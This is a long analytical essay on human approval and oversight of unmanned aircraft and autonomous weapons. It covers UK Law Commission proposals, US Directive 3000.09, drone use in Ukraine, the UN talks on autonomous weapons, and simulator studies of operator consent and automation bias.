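At the request of the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, the Law Commission asked in 2024 how to allocate civil and criminal responsibility when a system performs a pilot's functions or shares them with a person. UK law, like the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, treats a flight as autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene, and as remotely piloted otherwise. A stored response to a lost control link does not make a flight autonomous. A remote pilot may control the aircraft by hand, or just monitor its course and remain able to change it. The Law Commission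 noted that this definition did not require the monitoring to be continual or active.

The final report, published on 20 May 2026, keeps the definition. Some respondents proposed a separate role of "flight supervisor" for someone who oversees several automatic aircraft. The Law Commission rejected this because a person who can override the system, even if only by exception, is already a remote pilot. It also found the two roles hard to tell apart at this stage and wanted to stay consistent with the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. On commercial flights, the remote pilot would take on the responsibilities of an airliner's commander.

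Responsibility moves to the operating company when nobody can intervene. At present, a company running an autonomous flight has to allocate the duties that would otherwise fall to the remote pilot, such as avoiding collisions. The Commission thinks allocating them would be difficult without a pilot, and recommends requiring the company to use an aircraft that can perform them itself.

This line is clear, but it depends only on whether a person can act, not on whether they have a reason to. For example, the crew of Watchkeeper WK006 could still abort the landing but had no reason to, although the aircraft was military and came under other rules.

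Who approved a decision usually matters little to people hurt in an accident. Airlines and other carriers are strictly liable for the death or injury of passengers, meaning they pay even if they were not at fault. Aircraft owners, or companies that lease aircraft long term, are strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Commission expects both rules to work for unmanned aircraft, and leaves claims against manufacturers to a wider review of product liability.

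Criminal law is less settled. The law firm Weightmans summarised the Commission's provisional view as keeping criminal liability on operating companies. The final report recommends reforming the article of the Air Navigation Order 2016 that makes breaches of safety requirements a crime, because the article is too complicated and its defences are unclear. The government was due to give an interim response within six months of publication and a full one within a year.

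The report also proposes a rule for when people cannot reach the approver. On a passenger aircraft with a remote pilot, that pilot could authorise others to restrain a dangerous passenger. If contact is impracticable, passengers could act without permission, but only when they reasonably believe it is immediately necessary for safety. Cabin crew could also act to keep order. The rule settles in advance what people may do when the link is broken, and it gives more freedom to those with more training. This is a sensible model for delegated limits too.

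Elish argues that clear responsibility can be unfair when control is shared. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. News reports focused on the pilots' failure, although Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that aircraft model.

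Elish attributes part of the cause to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the pilot can be at fault. An approval gate could have the same defect. If the specification requires only that a request stay on the screen for sixty seconds, the equipment passes no matter how little the operator can learn in that time. In the example above, an operator with a 5 per cent detection rate formally approves 19 of every 20 wrong low passes.

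Elish's argument is limited to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not cover legal liability. The cases illustrate a pattern but do not show how common it is, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already placed the blame on the manufacturer. Slow, technical investigation can evidently protect operators from being wrongly blamed.

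A defender of gates can reply that naming an approver gives the organisation a reason to supply enough time and information. Someone who will have to explain a decision is likely to ask for the evidence first, and if the organisation refuses, there is a record of the refusal. The Law Commission makes a similar argument about checks before passenger flights. It wants the remote pilot alone to be legally responsible for them, even when ground staff do the work, because having one responsible person promotes clarity and therefore safety. It also suggests guidance on how information reaches the pilot, how much the pilot may delegate, and what happens if the pilot has doubts.

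The reply is convincing only if the approver can refuse without being punished for the delay and can get the gate changed. Personal blame can also make an approver too cautious. If fear of blame raises the detection rate from 0.7 to 0.8 but raises wrong rejections from 5 to 30 per cent, the gate's net gain on the low pass falls from 12.51 to 12.06. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to hold the organisation responsible for the time limit, the evidence and the number of requests, and the approver only for the judgement those conditions allowed.

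## Human approval of weapons release

People demand human approval most often for the release of a weapon, because a strike cannot be undone, someone has to answer for it, and the operator may have information about the target area that the aircraft lacks. But an attack involves several decisions, and "a human approves the strike" could refer to any of them.

### Six steps of an attack

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is searching a country road for mobile missile launchers. A person could approve something at each step of its attack.

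| Step | What happens | What a person could approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Sensors pick up a large vehicle under some trees | The area and hours of the search |
| Identifying | Software classifies the vehicle as a launcher | The classification |
| Choosing | The aircraft ranks this launcher above two others | The target |
| Authorising | Someone permits the attack | The release of the weapon |
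| Guiding | The weapon flies to the target | The aim point, or a change to it |
| Aborting | Someone, or the software, calls the attack off | Carrying on, if the weapon breaks off without a confirmation |

Designers usually put the approval gate at the authorising step. By then the software has found, classified and ranked a vehicle as a target, much as the X-45As had worked out which of them should attack before their pilot authorised the attack. If the software has mistaken a milk tanker for a launcher, the operator receives a request to attack a launcher. A separate gate for the classification would make the operator decide what the vehicle is before deciding whether to attack it. That may expose the mistake, but it gives the operator another request to answer.

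A commander can also give approval much earlier, for example by permitting attacks on any launcher of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square between 14:00 and 16:00. The aircraft can then go through all six steps without further approval, so nobody approves the attack on a particular vehicle.

The weapon normally flies on unless somebody aborts the strike. The abort step helps only if the operator still has a picture of the target, a working link and enough time to act.

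### The interval between approval and impact

The approval-to-impact interval is the time from a person's last approval to the weapon's impact. It includes any flight to the release point and the flight of the weapon itself. Even a careful check of the target covers only what was there at the time, so a longer interval allows more to change before the weapon strikes.

Suppose a vehicle comes down the road past the launcher every five minutes on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives during an interval T is

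P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the average rate of arrivals, here 0.2 a minute.

| Last approval | Interval | Chance that a vehicle arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a missile from 10 km, at 250 metres per second | 40 seconds | 12% |
| Choice of this launcher, 30 km before the release point, at 200 metres per second | 190 seconds | 47% |
| Search area and hours, before the flight | Up to two hours | Almost certain |

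Most of these vehicles may be irrelevant, but if one in ten is a reason to call off the attack, such a vehicle would still appear during a 40-second interval about 1.3 per cent of the time. The operator in the earlier example, who stops 70 per cent of wrong proposals when 2 per cent are wrong, approves a wrong proposal in 0.6 per cent of cases. Events after approval would then cause about twice as many bad strikes as mistaken approvals would. More careful checking before release would not prevent the strikes caused by those later events.

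The ability to abort shortens the period in which a vehicle can arrive too late for the operator to respond. Suppose the missile can turn away until five seconds before impact, and the operator needs 3.5 seconds to notice a vehicle and send the command. Only a vehicle that arrives in the last 8.5 seconds is then too late. The chance of that is about 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the operator cannot abort. If the link fails at release, the operator can no longer abort, so a vehicle that arrives at any point in the full 40 seconds is too late.

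The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently of one another and of the attack. That assumption fails after a first strike, when people may run towards the site to help. In air combat, the danger is more often that two aircraft cross paths and the missile follows the wrong one. A missile might take 50 seconds to cover 40 kilometres, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second travels 12.5 kilometres in that time.

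A short interval between approval and impact does not correct an error already present at approval. If an operator mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher, the approval is equally wrong whether it comes five seconds or an hour before impact.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on human approval of weapons release is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023. It covers armed aircraft and other weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unarmed aircraft, mines, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

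The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
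- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to choose the target before it attacks, whereas an operator-supervised weapon attacks unless a person intervenes. The boundary between them depends on how specific the person's choice is. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon ordered to attack "the three launchers on this road" is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack "any launcher of this type in the square" is autonomous.

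Homing missiles that lock on after launch are close to this boundary. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the targets the operator selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. This condition concerns the approval-to-impact interval, though the directive does not use that term, because the longer the missile flies before its seeker switches on, the more likely it is that something else has moved into view.

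US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government white paper of August 2018 called it a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. On this reading, human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they do not control it manually.

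The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It permits weapons that select targets themselves, and even with semi-autonomous weapons an operator may select a group of targets at once, so one decision can cover a dozen shots. A weapon must finish an engagement within a period and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". This limits how long a weapon can continue without operator input, but people set the limit separately for each weapon, and the directive gives no maximum.

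### The senior review

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons as systems, instead of requiring approval for every shot. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. At this second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that tests were realistic, that trained operators can readily understand the displays and controls, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

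Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel (equipment as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, again firing only at materiel
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming

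The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles does not mention sudden or massed attacks, so it is broader than the one for defending people. An unmanned aircraft that picks out and shoots down missiles aimed at itself could qualify if an operator supervised it. If the same aircraft searched for launchers to destroy, it would need the review, even with an operator supervising.

A changed weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This helps prevent correct proposals made by older software from being counted as evidence that an updated version is reliable, provided somebody recognises that the update is substantial.

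The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has since required notice of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to limit its waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

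A review and an approval gate catch different mistakes. Reviewers have months and can demand test results, so they may discover that the vision software confuses tankers with launchers. But only someone who sees a particular road shortly before impact can know what is on it, and the directive lets each weapon's designers and commanders decide whether a person will look.

### "In the loop"

Public statements often make the policy sound stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The phrase does not appear in the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an earlier article from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains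 that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

The official's statement may be true in the loose sense that a person always activates the weapon. But this includes both the commander who approved a two-hour search and the operator who approves one missile 40 seconds before impact.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy.

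The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. An operator who watches and can abort would satisfy that definition, and the memorandum does not require anyone to approve a shot beforehand.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force (Gallego, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.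 As with the directive, its effect depends on whether "authority" means deciding on each target or deciding to launch the mission.

Analysts disagree about how much of the directive needs rewriting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the memorandum, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse the existing categories.

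The CSIS proposal fits the six steps well. If one program chooses the targets and passes them to simple drones, each drone attacks only the targets it receives. Someone who assessed only the drones could miss that no person chose the targets. The existing definition might already cover this arrangement, since it refers to a weapon "system", but an explicit rule would leave less room for argument.

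### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is developing unmanned jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes include General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The operator may be a fighter pilot who is flying a crewed aircraft at the same time.

The Air Force and its contractors worked toward this arrangement in stages. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, on 21 October 2025. By February 2026, the YFQ-42A had flown for more than four hours on commands from an operator on the ground, according to Military Times (2026). Crewed fighters flew beside both prototypes in the summer but did not control them.

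In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an "airborne 'quarterback'" who issued "high-level tactical directives". The pilot directed only one aircraft, whose software turned the directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

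A high-level directive could be an order to attack one particular aircraft, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. It could also be an order to keep enemy aircraft out of an area, which would leave the choice of targets to the software. The YFQ-44A might fly the same way in both cases, but under the second order the pilot's last approval could come many minutes before a weapon is fired.

The programme has also fired live weapons. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) links to a July report of the first live-fire test, by a YFQ-44A, and D'Urso reproduces a photograph of the aircraft over the Mojave Desert after such a test. People running a range test normally know the target beforehand, so a successful firing is evidence that the aircraft and weapon work together, but not that an operator would recognise and refuse a bad shot.

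Official statements do not make clear who will authorise a shot in combat. The official who spoke to NOTUS promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. Military Times describes pilots as delegating tactical tasks while "retaining command authority". Both descriptions would fit either a pilot who approves every missile or one who sends the aircraft to clear an area and can call it back.

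In September 2026, the Air Force was preparing to use its new fighter drones in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed forces. Such an exercise could produce evidence that single flights lack. The organisers would have to include friendly aircraft that look like targets, and record how often pilots stopped a wrong attack and how long before simulated impact they last approved the attack.

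### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drone crews in Ukraine have faced a simpler form of this problem. Pilots there steer many attack drones by video. The link often fails near the target because the enemy is jamming it or the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. Without further help, the drone then usually misses, so jamming in effect aborts the attack.

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone stores the vehicle's appearance, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. If the link then fails, the drone continues to the target the pilot chose.

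Under the US definitions, which do not bind Ukraine, this would normally be a semi-autonomous weapon. The time between lock-on and impact is also short, since a drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 25 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. But the attack now continues once the link is lost, and nobody can abort it, even if a child comes out of a house beside the vehicle.

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that removing the need for constant manual control and a stable link raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3. These are broad estimates from a war in which crews choose when to use the equipment, so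 part of the gain may come from easier targets or better crews.

A hit rate also can't show how well oversight works, because it measures only how often the drone strikes the object it locked on to. Destroying an ambulance chosen by mistake would count as a hit. To assess oversight, researchers would need to know how often the chosen target was wrong and how often somebody noticed in time.

Smoke, poor light or foliage can hide the target, and a small camera may not distinguish a vehicle from its background. The software's behavior after it loses the target matters most for human approval. If it looks for the same vehicle where that vehicle should reappear, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice, but if it accepts any similar vehicle nearby, the drone has selected a new target. A designer who widens the search to raise the hit rate could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous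 one without changing anything the pilot sees.

People still make the decision to engage on most of these missions. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one such drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, so both armies have a strong reason to use fewer people per strike.

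CSIS is unclear about how autonomous fielded drones have become. It writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first claim fits better with the rest of its account, in which automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine but a commander decides on the attack.

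### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaign groups want to go further than the US directive and require what is usually called "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them does not have substantive control. Supporters generally want the weapon to behave predictably, and want people to understand the target and its surroundings, be able to intervene in time, and answer for the result.

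The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control", partly because "control" suggests that a person operates the weapon throughout. A captain who switches a ship's defensive guns to automatic when missiles approach has judged the danger and the surroundings, although nobody could control each shot in the seconds available. An operator with full manual control can still steer a missile into the wrong vehicle. Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

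Critics of the US wording can reply that each government decides what is appropriate, so the phrase rules out very little. "Meaningful" has a similar weakness, because two states could accept the term and still disagree about whether a two-hour search for launchers complies with it.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it called for human supervision and timely intervention, along with limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them. Limits on duration and area would restrict how much circumstances can change after a person's last decision. A time limit, such as ten minutes, would also be easier to check than the quality of an officer's judgment.

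Such limits have military drawbacks. An aircraft that must contact its operator every ten minutes for a new approval needs a link that an enemy will try to jam, and it may give away its position when it transmits. These drawbacks are a strong argument against a single limit for all weapons. The argument is weaker for an aircraft hunting vehicles on a civilian road, where traffic can change the scene within a minute.

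### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the work in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Its 2023 mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

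The draft combines the rival phrases and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiations on the basis of that draft. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient. China has supported a ban in principle, but its narrow definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so a weapon with an abort command would not be banned.

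The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a follow-up resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to agree on binding rules by 2026. The experts' mandate ended at the review conference, which was scheduled for 16 to 20 November. In early December, no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force.

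Supporters of a treaty could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, as states did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That would remove the veto and probably produce clearer rules on human control. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, and the states with the most advanced unmanned aircraft could stay out of this one too.

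## Experiments on approving, vetoing and delegating

A rule that a person must approve an action, or must be able to stop it, prevents mistakes only if that person notices them. In the low-pass example, an approval gate was better than letting the aircraft act alone if the operator caught more than 7.5 per cent of wrong proposals, but it was better than a ban only if the operator caught more than about 58 per cent. Simulator experiments give some idea of how often people notice errors, but many measured something else, such as targets destroyed or how busy the operators felt. People can do well on those measures while missing most of the machine's errors.

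### Consent compared with exception

In an early comparison, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 participants direct one, two or four simulated aircraft to find and attack targets. The participants worked under manual control, by consent and by exception. The decision aid was correct either every time or 95 per cent of the time.

Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) summarise the results in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army. Mission efficiency (targets destroyed divided by missiles fired) and aircraft survival were both highest under consent. Participants' situation awareness was also best under consent, and it was worst under exception.

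With the 95 per cent aid, participants reported a higher workload under consent than under exception because they double-checked the aid's proposals. When the tasks were complex, they tended to prefer exception, although they performed worse with it.

Mission efficiency does not measure how often operators detect wrong proposals. An operator who approves 20 attacks without looking, one of them wrong, can reach 95 per cent efficiency with a detection rate of zero. An aid that is wrong once in 20 proposals also gives each participant very few errors to catch. The experiment is therefore better evidence that consent works as a way to run a mission than that it stops wrong proposals.

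A second study by Ruff and other colleagues in 2004, with two or four aircraft, did not reproduce the advantage. The software proposed new routes and target identifications, and under management by exception the operator had a set time to object. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in performance between the two arrangements. Participants hardly used the automation under either one, although they used it slightly more when time was short, so the study is a weak test of how well people judge proposals.

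Perceived workload rose with time pressure under exception but stayed about the same under consent, although the researchers had expected exception to relieve operators when time was short. One plausible reason is that an operator who doubts a proposal can leave it unanswered under consent, but under exception has to resolve those doubts before the countdown ends.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a similar problem in air traffic control. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on an imagined future system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. Controllers in such a system face a dilemma about when to step in, because acting early may disrupt a flight that would have resolved the problem without help, while waiting until the problem is obvious leaves less time to solve it. A longer veto window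 eases this dilemma only if evidence arrives during the extra time.

### Four kinds of scheduling support

Cummings and Mitchell tested four kinds of scheduling support on people supervising four simulated aircraft. The aircraft had orders to destroy air defence targets, each within a set period.

| Support | What the software provided |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | A text table of targets, deadlines and next actions |
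| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions to delay particular targets |
| Super-active | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it, on up to 30 seconds' notice |

The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, with an average age of about 26. Three people used each version. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and the other with 13. The simulation ran at about four times normal speed.

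The four groups performed about equally well with seven events, but with 13 the active group scored significantly lower than each of the others. This looks like the opposite of the 2002 result, because the active version is the closest of the four to management by consent.

However, the experiment tested advice about a timetable more than consent to an aircraft's action. In the active version, the software proposed moving a deadline, and the operator then had to ask a higher command for the delay. The command almost always agreed if the request came 15 minutes before the deadline and always refused if the deadline was imminent. Operators still armed and fired the weapons themselves.

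The advice did harm because the display highlighted every predicted clash between deadlines in the same way, although clashes 10 to 15 minutes away were much less certain than those in the next five. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely and kept requesting delays.

*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, by Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, describes the cycle that followed. Operators had no clear point at which to stop improving the schedule. A delay that fixed one clash could create another, which added work, and busier operators relied even more on whatever stood out on the screen. The display made clashes stand out, but not targets that an aircraft was about to reach too late.

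The same experiment gives a rough measure of how often people let a wrong attack happen. Commanders sometimes withdrew a target by text message, and the operator then had to keep the aircraft from destroying it. Across the 12 participants, aircraft destroyed seven withdrawn targets in the sessions with 13 events and one in the sessions with seven events. Each participant had three chances to make this error in the 13-event sessions, or 36 in all, so the failure rate there was at least 19 per cent. It was higher if some operators never guided an aircraft to a withdrawn target.

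Cummings and Mitchell suggest that people in the super-active group relied too much on the automation. That group understood current events best, judging by its answers to questions during the session, but destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the fuller report by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), also found that management by exception performed best on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets.

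Automation bias does not fully explain this pattern, because the manual group, which had no software firing for it, also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. The differences in wrong attacks among the four groups were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight errors and three people per group. Cummings and Mitchell's advice to avoid management by exception for weapons but consider it for reconnaissance is sensible, mainly because a mistaken photograph does little harm.

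### Airline pilots who consent

Better evidence on consent comes from crewed aircraft. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances. The automation proposed to carry out each clearance but could act only with the pilot's consent. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

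*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two types of conflict that occurred. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. For example, it might break a restriction on the flight or call for a descent to an altitude above the aircraft's present one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unwanted way.

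Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor system feedback and pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains why extra actions are so hard to catch. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular instruments for the change they expect, instead of scanning them all. On some aircraft, for example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes all the altitude restrictions for the approach, since they may no longer apply. A pilot who checks that the new runway appears on the display will see it and have no reason to look for the missing restrictions.

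Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error. The page was a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers.

An approval request should show the operator of an unmanned aircraft everything that approving it would change. If approving a detour to a roof also cancels the minimum height for the next leg, the operator will probably check the detour and overlook the cancelled limit. Software can compare the old and new plans and list the differences, including those the operator did not ask for.

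Pilots' preferences also fit the evidence poorly. In an earlier survey by Olson and Sarter, summarised by Chen and colleagues, most airline pilots preferred consent in normal conditions because it gave them more control. They preferred exception under time pressure or high workload, and for tasks that were complex or unimportant. Handing over unimportant tasks is reasonable, but handing over complex ones under time pressure leaves the pilot to catch errors in the conditions where the experiment found detection hardest.

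### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without adequate checking, can lead people to act on a false prompt or to miss an event because no prompt appeared. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which participants had flight instruments and a computer aid. They followed false prompts 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted the computer. When the computer gave no prompt for an event that the instruments clearly showed, they missed it about 41 per cent of the time, while people without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events.

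An operator who errs on 65 per cent of false prompts detects 35 per cent of them. A 35 per cent detection rate lies between the two thresholds for the low pass, so with this operator the gate would be worth having only if a ban were impossible.

Other experiments in the review by Chen and colleagues asked people to notice different things.

| What people had to notice | How many did |
| --- | --- |
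| A wrong diagnosis from a fault-finding aid | About half of the participants |
| Changes that should have led pilots to revise a flight plan | About 30 per cent of the changes |
| Unexpected changes in the mode of an automated system | One of 32 |

None of these tasks is an approval gate on an unmanned aircraft, and their figures should not be averaged. The last task is the least comparable because the pilots were not prompted to make a decision when the mode changed. An approval request at least directs operators' attention to a proposal, but it does not help them notice errors outside the request, such as a camera that has stopped updating.

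People can also trust a machine too little. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of participants tended to disregard a target detection aid even though they knew it performed better than they did. In another set of experiments, when participants made their own decision before seeing the machine's, they tended to stick to it even when it was worse. They relied on the machine too much when its answer appeared together with the scene.

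A designer could use this by showing the flood operator the picture of the roof before the aircraft's interpretation of it. The operator might then notice that the "people" are chimney pots, but would also reject correct sightings more often and take longer over each request. Showing the picture first is worthwhile for a low pass over power lines, but probably not for an extra photograph.

Wickens and Dixon combined earlier studies and found that diagnostic aids less than about 70 per cent reliable were worse than no aid. More reliable aids improve performance overall, but people also rely on them more when they are wrong. If software makes half as many errors but operators catch half as large a share of them, the number that get through may hardly fall. For example, if 40 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and operators catch 60 per cent of the errors, 16 get through, compared with 14 if 20 are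 wrong and operators catch 30 per cent.

False alarms make people less willing to act on an alert, whereas missed events make them watch the automated task more closely and neglect other work. The effect of a false alarm depends partly on whether people can see a reason for it. Lees and Lee found that alerts that were legitimate but needed no response increased trust and compliance. An operator may therefore tolerate a needless request more readily if it was prompted by a real rain cloud that turned away than if there was no cloud.

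### How often to ask for a new plan

Software can produce new plans far faster than a person can judge them. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, by Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), examined the effects of frequent prompts to consider a new plan. Participants supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked the hostile ones. A light and a sound prompted participants every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or five times in a ten-minute session.

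A participant could accept the new plan, reject it or try to change it. Until the participant approved a new plan, the vehicles kept following the last approved one, although they could swap tasks among themselves. This was management by consent, so not responding had the same effect as rejecting the plan.

More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance. Participants who worked with the planner performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored its prompts. Video game players tended to cooperate with it more. Poor performance was associated with disagreement about when to consider a new plan and with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. About 35 per cent of participants said they found the planner frustrating.

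One remedy is to let operators choose the interval between prompts. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial that could set the interval anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 seconds in another and 120 seconds in the third.

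The participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but many stayed near the starting value. The median of their average intervals between prompts was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 when they started at 45, and 93 when they started at 120. Performance was also significantly worse in sessions that started with more frequent prompts. The participants regulated their workload by choosing when to switch tasks, but the starting value still influenced how often they were interrupted.

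A designer should therefore treat the initial setting as a safety decision, even if the operator can change it. The interval between prompts could also depend on how much a new plan would improve on the current one. In these experiments, a plan qualified for a prompt if the software predicted a 10 per cent improvement, and the researchers held plans back to keep the prompts regular. An operational system could raise that threshold when the operator is busy and prompt immediately if the current plan has become unsafe.

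### Where human guidance helped

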